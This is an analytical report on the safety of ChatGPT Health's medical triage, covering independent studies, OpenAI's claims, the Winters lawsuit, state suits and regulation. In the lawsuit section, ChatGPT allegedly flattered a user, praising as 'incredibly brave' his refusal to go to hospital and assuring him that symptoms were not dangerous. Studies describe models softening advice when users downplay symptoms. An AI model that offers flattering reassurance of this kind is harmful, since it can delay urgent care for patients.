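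During the review, the researchers added four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses. Combining these with the earlier emergencies lowers the error rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure is a good estimate of errors in ordinary use, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose. The Medical Economics headline *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026) is too broad, because the 52% figure is based on cases of asthma and ketoacidosis.

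Another reviewer thought people in a true emergency would be more likely to call 911 than to ask ChatGPT. That is probably right when they recognize the emergency, but people don't always recognize one. In OpenAI's own story about Ayrin Santoso's mother, the family blamed her loss of vision on fatigue.

EMARKETER's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios* reports that OpenAI told NBC News the test did not reflect typical use, because the product is designed for back-and-forth questions that add context. The researchers' prompt did tell ChatGPT to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters even if it would normally ask a question.

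### What happened when researchers changed the format

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the format had caused the errors. ChatGPT Health was unavailable in the researchers' region, so they tested other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The first experiment used 17 original scenarios. In an asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 responses when it had to choose from lettered options, but in all 25 when it could answer freely. Two Google models showed a similar change, while two Anthropic models were right every time in both formats. An early version of the article concluded that the multiple-choice format caused the failures and that natural conversation would largely correct them.

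The researchers withdrew that general claim after a second experiment with the original 60 vignettes. A physician checked versions rewritten in a patient's own words, and six models answered them in several formats. Overall accuracy changed little, from 79% to 84%, but results for the four emergency vignettes varied widely.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
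|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's own words | Free text | 50% |
| Patient's own words | One letter only | 21% |

Letting models answer freely made the measured result worse. Two AI graders had to fit the free-text answers to the original scale, which has no level between "within 24–48 hours" and "now". Models often told the patient to be seen today, and to go to the emergency department if a blood sugar reading was high or a symptom returned. The graders generally put such advice in the 24–48 hour category, so it counted as an error. A physician reviewed a sample of 23 from all the free-text answers and considered 20 of them safe.

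Fraile Navarro and colleagues show that the original 52% is not a stable error rate for chatbots, but they don't show that ChatGPT Health's advice was safe. In the original test, ChatGPT Health chose an option that explicitly allowed a wait of up to 48 hours, and a patient with severe asthma might have followed that advice. The physician in the second experiment doubted that the symptoms-only asthma case needed the emergency department, so the disagreement is partly about medicine and partly about format.

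Giving each model only one message also left OpenAI's main objection untested. About 60% of the free-text answers made their advice on emergency care depend on facts the model didn't have, and 37% asked the patient a question, but the patient couldn't reply as they could in a real chat.

### Whether follow-up questions solve the problem

OpenAI's objection is persuasive only if models ask for missing facts when they need them. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested this with 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It used real medical questions and conversations, adapted so that the patient revealed information in stages. At each stage, the model could ask for more information, suggest self-care, or recommend ordinary or urgent medical care.

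The models asked for more information only 19% of the time when that was the right step. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 34%. Without that instruction, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care at 16% of the stages where the patient needed it, and recommended it at 18% of the stages where the patient did not. "Urgent" included same-day care, so some of these errors were not about whether to go to an emergency department.

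The scoring may be too strict. When one user wrote only "I feel dizzy", ChatGPT gave self-care advice, listed signs that required a 911 call, and then asked four sets of questions. Hua and colleagues thought it should have asked the questions first, with only brief precautions. Their order would be easier for a dizzy person to follow, but ChatGPT's longer answer could help someone having a stroke who never sends a second message. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to help create the cases and classify the answers, although people checked samples of its work.

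*Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts* (Auger and Scott, 2026) varied how much information models received about simulated patients with headaches. With a full history, GPT-5.2 included the correct diagnosis in its list 97.5% of the time, and GPT-5-mini did so 85% of the time. The researchers then removed up to 80% of the clinical facts and asked whether the patient needed a scan or a spinal tap. GPT-5.2 left the question undecided in only 14% of cases, up from 5% with a full history. The figure for GPT-5-mini rose from 3.5% to 7%.

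GPT-5-mini also recommended self-care or routine follow-up in up to 55% of some life- or sight-threatening emergencies. This supports the concern about the model that ran ChatGPT Health in January. But the researchers gave the models finished transcripts, so the models could not ask the patient questions, although they could decline to decide.

A longer conversation can also make advice worse. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes tests in which simulated users talked to triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and an open medical model. The chatbots first recognized emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy and suspected meningitis in a child, but gave less cautious advice when the user played the symptoms down with remarks such as "literally just a tiny amount" and "it's basically stopped". The researchers considered that these remarks added no new clinical information. The second could reasonably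 affect a doctor's assessment, but a worried person may also say it to avoid a trip to hospital.

These studies tested either models without the ChatGPT Health interface or chatbots built for other settings, so they don't give an error rate for ChatGPT Health. They do weaken the assumption that more conversation will make triage safe.

### OpenAI's 99% figures

At the July launch briefing, OpenAI's Ashley Alexander said the company's "latest GPT-5 models" recommended immediate emergency care more than 99% of the time when people needed it. In the same evaluations, the models avoided unnecessary emergency referrals 99% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare.

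OpenAI does not appear to have published the test behind these figures. The figures are not in its launch post, and Alexander's published remarks don't give the number of emergencies, the conditions they covered, who decided the right answers or whether the models could ask questions. The number of emergencies matters because a company would need about 300 independent cases with no misses to show with 95% confidence that a model misses fewer than 1% of emergencies.

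The figures may still be correct. By July, free ChatGPT users had GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users also had GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI was describing newer models than the one Mount Sinai tested. The mix of cases could also explain much of the difference. Even the January model was right about every textbook stroke and allergic reaction, so a test of mostly such cases would give a very high score.

OpenAI has published more about HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, its general tests of health answers. Physicians write scoring criteria for realistic health conversations, covering accuracy, communication, missing context and whether the answer recommends suitable care. *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that HealthBench supplies a conversation and scores the next reply. A model can therefore score well overall by giving many clear, accurate answers while missing a few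 emergencies, and the score doesn't show what a patient would do next.

In another comparison, OpenAI asked physicians to answer representative health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians rated answers from the newer GPT-5.5 Instant higher and found that they less often missed warning signs or failed to recommend a needed referral. The comparison is useful because it measures ChatGPT against doctors rather than against perfect answers, but OpenAI ran it, and the doctors couldn't examine patients as they would in a clinic.

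OpenAI also monitors real conversations. It said in June that the share of health answers flagged for a possible factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. It did not give the starting rate, so the fall could be from 7% to 2% or from 0.7% to 0.2%. Factual errors also differ from triage errors, since an answer can describe asthma accurately and still tell the patient to wait too long.

Even if both 99% figures hold in ordinary use, the remaining errors matter because so many people use ChatGPT. Suppose one in 100 people who ask about symptoms has an emergency, a rate invented for illustration. Among 10,000 of them, ChatGPT would recognize 99 of the 100 emergencies and send 99 other people to emergency care, so half of those it sent would not need to go. If 33 million people ask about symptoms each week, the rough estimate based on Microsoft's data, ChatGPT would miss 3,300 emergencies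 a week, though some of those people would seek help anyway.

### Independent tests of later models

A test of questions about breathing and lung problems found fewer errors than the January test. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 rated urgency too low in 7 of 150 responses and too high in 8. It rated 4 of the 50 high-risk cases (8%) too low, and one of those errors was severe. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 made more errors.

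The 8% miss rate and OpenAI's figure may cover different kinds of patient. OpenAI's figure covers only immediate emergency care, but a high-risk patient may need a doctor the same day without needing an ambulance. If "high-risk" does mean much the same as "emergency", the two figures are hard to reconcile, because a model that missed only 1% of such cases would have less than a 0.2% chance of missing four or more out of 50.

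The severity of an error matters as well as its frequency. *ELICITED* (2026) tested AI models on conversations based on hospital records and compared their ratings with a five-level emergency scale. GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were off by several levels less often than some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They also expressed less confidence when they badly underestimated an emergency, which could help determine when a product should direct someone to a human.

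The chatbots' reported confidence was much less useful in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026). The chatbots underestimated the urgency of 23 psychiatric emergencies and reported high confidence every time. They also reported high confidence in almost 96% of all their rated answers, so it could not have helped users spot the dangerous ones.

Zhu and colleagues tested newer OpenAI models, from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.1, in simulated online consultations. The models had to act as doctors, which included ordering tests and writing notes. They scored between 77 and 88 for triage and referral, but these scores don't measure how often they missed emergencies. The test was independent of OpenAI, but the researchers work for Ant Group, a Chinese company with its own health chatbot.

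OpenAI's newer models may well be safer than GPT-5-mini, but nobody appears to have published an independent triage test of GPT-6.2 or repeated the Mount Sinai test on the current product.

### People with and without a chatbot

A model can give good advice that people don't use well. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a randomized trial with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read medical scenarios written for the trial, then tried to identify a likely condition and choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers assigned each participant to one of three chatbots or to a control group that could use any source.

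When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

The gap arose in the conversation between participant and chatbot. A model tested alone received the whole scenario, while participants chose which details to type and often left out important ones. The models sometimes misinterpreted what participants typed or gave different advice for similar descriptions. Even when a chatbot suggested the right condition, participants didn't always recognize it among the other suggestions or include it in their final answer. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots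 giving medical advice* (2026) emphasizes inaccurate and inconsistent information, but participants' difficulty in using correct information is at least as important for a product aimed at the public.

The trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, older models from 2024, so it can't show how people would do with ChatGPT Health. Newer models may ask better questions, and connected records could supply facts that users forget. But records won't contain a chest pain that began ten minutes ago, and users still have to describe it and act on the answer. The participants also weren't ill. A person in pain might describe symptoms more carefully, or panic and leave out more.

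*SymptomAI* (2026), a larger and more realistic study, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users in the United States to one of five AI symptom assessments, some of which prompted the model to ask follow-up questions. Clinicians compared the suggested diagnoses with those of other clinicians and rated them for accuracy and possible harm. A similar trial of ChatGPT Health could also check whether users sought the right care.

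### The evidence a device review would need

The available designs answer different questions about risk.

| Design | What it can measure | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Written cases given to a model | Which errors it makes, and whether a detail changes its advice | How often such cases occur among users |
| Simulated conversations | Whether it asks useful questions and keeps to sound advice | Whether real patients would answer in the same way |
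| Randomized trials with invented illnesses | Whether a chatbot improves people's decisions | What people do when they are ill |
| Monitoring of real chats | Which problems recur, and whether they become rarer | What happened to the user afterwards |

Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health AI may need safety evaluation before launch, much as medical devices do. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji considers real-world triage the decisive test for diagnostic AI aimed at patients, and thinks human clinicians currently triage better than AI does.

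The FDA's requirements would depend on the device's intended use and route to market. The agency cleared UpDoc without clinical testing, but UpDoc doesn't interpret symptoms. For software that tells the public whether symptoms need emergency care, the FDA would ordinarily expect the maker to define who should use it and for which decisions. The maker would also need to set limits on acceptable errors in advance, then test the finished product on cases that represent those users. Since patients would use it alone, the FDA would probably want evidence that ordinary people understand the advice and can follow it.

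The published studies don't show how reliable the current ChatGPT Health is. The Mount Sinai study tested ChatGPT Health itself, but with an older model and a small set of emergencies. It also used test results typed into the chat instead of connected medical records, so it can't show whether ChatGPT finds the right result in a long file or detects an outdated medication list. OpenAI says physicians tested the product extensively with connected health data before launch, but its launch post gives no error rates from those tests.

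A device maker would also need a way to control later changes to its product and investigate reports of harm. Scott Winters alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT's advice delayed treatment for a blood clot in the lung. An individual report like this can reveal a dangerous failure but not how common it is. The competency assessment the FDA is considering would address some of these problems before a product goes on sale. To measure harm in use, OpenAI could ask users for permission to check their connected records for emergency visits soon after ChatGPT told them they could wait.

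## What courts and states do in the absence of device regulation

A court can hold OpenAI liable for harmful medical advice without deciding whether ChatGPT is a medical device. Under device law, that classification depends on what the maker intends the product for. In California, where OpenAI is based, product liability law also covers uses the maker could reasonably foresee, and OpenAI publishes figures on how many people ask ChatGPT about their health. The disclaimer "not intended for diagnosis" therefore protects the company less in an injury case than it does with the FDA, though it still has some value as a warning. A plaintiff must also prove that the advice caused the injury.

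### Scott Winters's lawsuit

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July 2026, the day before ChatGPT Health opened to American adults. Winters says ChatGPT talked him out of getting care for a condition that nearly killed him. The account below consists of allegations from Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit wrote with other lawyers for Winters.

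Winters began using ChatGPT in June 2024, when it ran on GPT-4o. He had digestive and prostate problems, and felt that doctors had largely dismissed his symptoms. Over time he uploaded X-rays and laboratory results. In October 2024, when he asked about a numb thigh, ChatGPT advised him to consult a health care provider. By March 2025 it was giving him a daily dosing schedule for two supplements, and now rarely advised him to see a professional.

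In June 2025 Winters had a dizzy spell at home and another while preaching. An emergency crew examined him after the second and said he appeared stable. ChatGPT attributed the dizziness to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure. It drew up a recovery plan and assured him that he was right to stay in his recliner. On 10 June he was too dizzy to stand and crawled to the bathroom. He sent ChatGPT a photo of the floor between him and the recliner, and it explained how to scoot back. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, ChatGPT called his choice "incredibly brave".

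Winters called 911 with chest pain and shortness of breath on 13 July, hours after ChatGPT had told him that tenderness in his groin was "not something dangerous". Doctors found large blood clots in both lungs (a pulmonary embolism) and attributed them to his lack of movement. One doctor wrote that he did not believe Winters had dysautonomia.

All this happened six months before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health. The complaint describes the newer product as built on GPT-4o's "foundational architecture", but the Mount Sinai researchers who tested it in January 2026 logged a different model, GPT-5-mini. The case is therefore weak evidence about ChatGPT Health's safety. It is more relevant to how people use such a product, because Winters did manually much of what ChatGPT Health makes easy. He gave the chatbot his records, and its memory feature kept details of his health for later conversations.

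Winters wants damages and several court orders. One would halt OpenAI's consumer health products, including ChatGPT Health, until independent auditors find them safe. That would resemble FDA review before sale, except that the complaint includes no standard for the auditors to apply. Another would require ChatGPT to refuse questions about diagnosis and treatment, with safeguards users can't bypass. That order might have protected Winters, but it could also have blocked the warnings that helped Fidji Simo and Ayrin Santoso's mother.

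SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as replying that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that people should never rely on it instead of getting medical care. He added that treating a chatbot as the only explanation for someone's medical decisions oversimplifies the issue, a point Ashley Alexander also made at the launch briefing.

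The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* described the case as reportedly the first to claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice, though an earlier suit arguably fits that description. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reported in May that the family of Sam Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose, had sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT "actively recommended" combining the anti-anxiety drug Xanax with kratom, a herbal supplement. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) covers another suit about advice on treating a man's mental health problems.

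These cases may take a long time. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 earlier suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Those suits mainly concern psychological harm, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Tech Justice Law has since filed more cases and expects its four suits from October to join the same proceeding. It is unclear whether Winters's case will join it.

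### Duty, warning and causation

Winters brings eight claims. Four are the usual product-liability claims of defective design and failure to warn, each under both negligence and strict liability, which doesn't require proof that the maker was careless. The other four concern practicing medicine without a license, unfair competition, Altman's alleged personal role in rushing GPT-4o's safety tests, and privacy, which Winters's lawyers interpret as including freedom from manipulation of his thoughts.

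To prove negligence, Winters must first show that OpenAI owed him a duty of care. OpenAI has contested duty in a case about a shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have foreseen the attack and did not owe anyone a warning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is harder to make against Winters, because he described his symptoms to ChatGPT himself.

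Under California law, a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Winters blames ChatGPT's agreeable tone, memory and regular offers of further help, which he says made him rely on it. His lawyers argue that a safer design was possible, noting that ChatGPT already refuses requests for copyrighted song lyrics. But recognizing a request for lyrics is much easier than telling dangerous dizziness from harmless dizziness. OpenAI could also point to users whom ChatGPT has helped.

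OpenAI may dispute that ChatGPT is a "product", since product liability law developed around physical goods. The complaint allows for this by calling it a product "and/or product-like software". In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. That ruling doesn't bind a California court, and the distinction is hard to apply to Winters, who complains about both ChatGPT's design and its advice.

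The disclaimer matters most to the claims about warnings. Winters says the product's only label was a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information. This doesn't warn a sick person that the chatbot might talk them out of seeing a doctor. A jury might also think that a specific assurance, such as "not something dangerous", outweighed a general label. OpenAI could answer that ChatGPT sometimes mentioned doctors, and that Winters repeatedly asked whether it was certain he didn't need one, which suggests he knew it could be wrong.

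OpenAI's terms leave much of the responsibility with users, but they may protect the company less than they appear to. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), the California Supreme Court held that a car dealer could not use its contract with the buyer to limit its strict liability for injuries. If ChatGPT is a product, the same principle could apply to OpenAI. The terms would still be evidence that the company told people not to rely on the output.

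Causation may be the hardest part of the case. Winters's lawyers argue both that staying in the recliner caused the clots and that ChatGPT's reassurance delayed treatment. His doctors thought immobility caused the embolism, which supports the first theory, but they also thought smaller clots might have caused his earlier symptoms. If so, he may already have had clots when ChatGPT told him to rest. That possibility weakens the first theory and strengthens the second, because a doctor might have found the clots in June.

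OpenAI can point out that the emergency crew didn't send Winters to hospital, that he was often too dizzy to move anyway, and that people close to him urged him to get care. Its remark about the "whole story" is essentially an argument about causation. Winters only has to prove that the advice was a substantial factor in his injury, so this argument is not a complete defense. But a jury could reduce his damages if it thought he was partly at fault.

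Parts of the complaint seem to come from other cases against OpenAI. It seeks damages for "successors-in-interest", a term for people who sue on behalf of someone who has died, although Winters is alive. It also includes the claim that consumers wouldn't expect a chatbot to encourage delusions, though Winters doesn't allege that this happened to him. His lawyers may be able to correct these passages.

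### Practicing medicine without a license

California prohibits anyone from practicing medicine without a physician's certificate. Winters's lawyers argue that OpenAI broke this law when ChatGPT diagnosed dysautonomia and recommended medicines, and they want to use the violation to prove negligence. Under California's rules of evidence, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if it broke a law, the violation caused the injury, and the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury to that kind of person. OpenAI would then have to show that it acted with due care.

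The argument that ChatGPT practices medicine goes further than the argument that it is a medical device. A device maker can ask the FDA for permission to sell its product, but a company can't get a physician's certificate for software. If a court decided that personalized answers about symptoms are the practice of medicine, OpenAI might have to stop giving them in California, even if they were accurate. A judge may hesitate to go that far under a law written for people. OpenAI could also argue that explaining health information isn't practicing medicine, but that argument is harder to make about the plan for combining two antidepressants that Winters alleges ChatGPT offered him.

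Winters's lawyers also rely on a newer California law, section 4999.9 of the Business and Professions Code, which took effect in January 2026. It prohibits AI developers from using terms or phrases, in advertising or in the product, that imply that a licensed human professional is providing the care or advice. His embolism was in July 2025, so he probably cannot rely on this law.

The law would be a poor fit for ChatGPT Health, since OpenAI says openly that ChatGPT is not a doctor. Winters's lawyers argue that ChatGPT implied it had a license by sounding confident and drawing on his medical history, but the law covers wording that suggests a licensed person is giving the advice. A chatbot that identifies itself as software can therefore give dangerous advice without breaking this law. The law would apply much better to an app that introduces itself as a cardiologist.

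### What FDA approval would change

FDA approval can protect a company from some lawsuits. In 1976 Congress barred states from imposing safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones for a medical device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a catheter burst in his artery. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, the strictest route, so the Supreme Court held that the 1976 law blocked his claims for negligence and strict liability. A jury verdict that the design was unsafe would in effect have added a state requirement to the FDA's.

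Clearance gives manufacturers much less protection from lawsuits. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker part that the FDA had cleared as equivalent to an older device. The FDA had mainly checked that the two devices were similar and had not imposed specific safety requirements on the new one.

ChatGPT Health has neither approval nor clearance, so OpenAI can't use the *Riegel* defense. To use it, the company would first have to accept that at least part of the product is a device, then provide the clinical evidence that premarket approval requires. The defense would cover only what the FDA had approved, and patients could still sue if OpenAI broke the FDA's own requirements. This probably gives OpenAI little incentive to seek approval for a product that changes as often as ChatGPT Health.

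The lack of approval doesn't prove that OpenAI was negligent, and none of Winters's eight claims depends on it. Private citizens can't sue to enforce the federal device statute, though they can sometimes rely on similar duties in state law. Winters's lawyers cite the Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health and call for safety evaluation before sale, "analogous to medical devices". They write that the product missed emergencies in more than half of acute cases, but don't mention that this figure comes from only two conditions.

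### Lawsuits by nine states

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026 under its deceptive and unfair trade practices law and on other grounds. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the suit makes ten claims and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Much of the case is about children, suicide and violence. The medical allegations in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) concern the difference between how OpenAI promotes ChatGPT and how reliable it is.

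Florida alleges that OpenAI encouraged people in social media posts to trust ChatGPT to manage their health care, without disclosing in those posts that it can be wrong. The state says OpenAI knows that Americans use ChatGPT to help them choose care, and that the company's promotion led users to believe the chatbot can diagnose illness. Florida also cites Sam Nelson's death.

Florida relies on the British randomized trial by Bean and colleagues as evidence that chatbots are unreliable. Two participants in the trial described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and a chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Florida also says that AI misdiagnosed people as often as they misdiagnosed themselves, which isn't quite what the trial found. The models usually identified a relevant condition when given the full description. The trial still supports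 the state's argument about advertising, since consumers have to get their answers through a conversation.

Florida's lawyers state that they bring no federal claims, so they don't have to prove that ChatGPT is a device. But if they prove that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT for managing health care, the FDA could cite the same posts as evidence of intended use. The lawsuits may also make public internal documents about what OpenAI knew.

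On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight states share lawyers and that their complaints contain large identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. They cite dangerous medical advice as one example of harm, alongside violence, suicide and delusions.

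*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, as saying that OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe "while it's giving dangerous medical advice". It also reports OpenAI's reply that the company had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", would keep adding safeguards, and wanted to work with states on rules for the whole AI industry. The reply addresses the allegations about children but not medical advice to adults.

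A disclaimer on a help page may not defeat these claims, because an advertisement can mislead people who never open the help page. OpenAI can argue that showing ChatGPT as useful for health questions doesn't promise a diagnosis. The result may depend on the advertisements, and nine state courts could reach different conclusions.

### State laws and federal attempts to limit them

Some states have passed laws on AI in mental health care. In 2025 Illinois prohibited companies from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Nevada prohibited AI providers from claiming that their systems can provide mental or behavioral health care. Utah required mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI. None of these laws was written to cover questions to a general chatbot about physical health, such as chest pain or a blood test.

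The Trump administration wants fewer state laws on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on enforcing such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a proposal to Congress for a national framework that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety.

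An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. It also has little bearing on Winters's main claims, which rely on general rules about dangerous products that apply to ladders as well as chatbots. Congress could override those rules for AI, but that may be politically difficult, since seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October are Republicans.

### The Federal Trade Commission and Congress

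The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive health claims whether or not a product is a medical device. In September 2025 it ordered OpenAI and six other companies to provide information about chatbots that act as companions, mainly to learn how these chatbots affect children and teenagers. The FTC used its power to study an industry, not to punish companies, and the inquiry was not about the accuracy of medical advice.

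In Congress, the GUARD Act is more relevant to the dispute over ChatGPT Health, although it too is mainly about protecting minors. The version senators introduced in October 2025 would prohibit chatbots from claiming to be licensed professionals, including physicians. It would also require them to tell users, at the start of each conversation and at regular intervals, that the chatbot doesn't provide medical services and that users should consult a licensed professional. Winters alleges that such reminders became rarer the more he used ChatGPT, and the bill would require them to continue. But a reminder could still appear next to an answer saying that a symptom is harmless.
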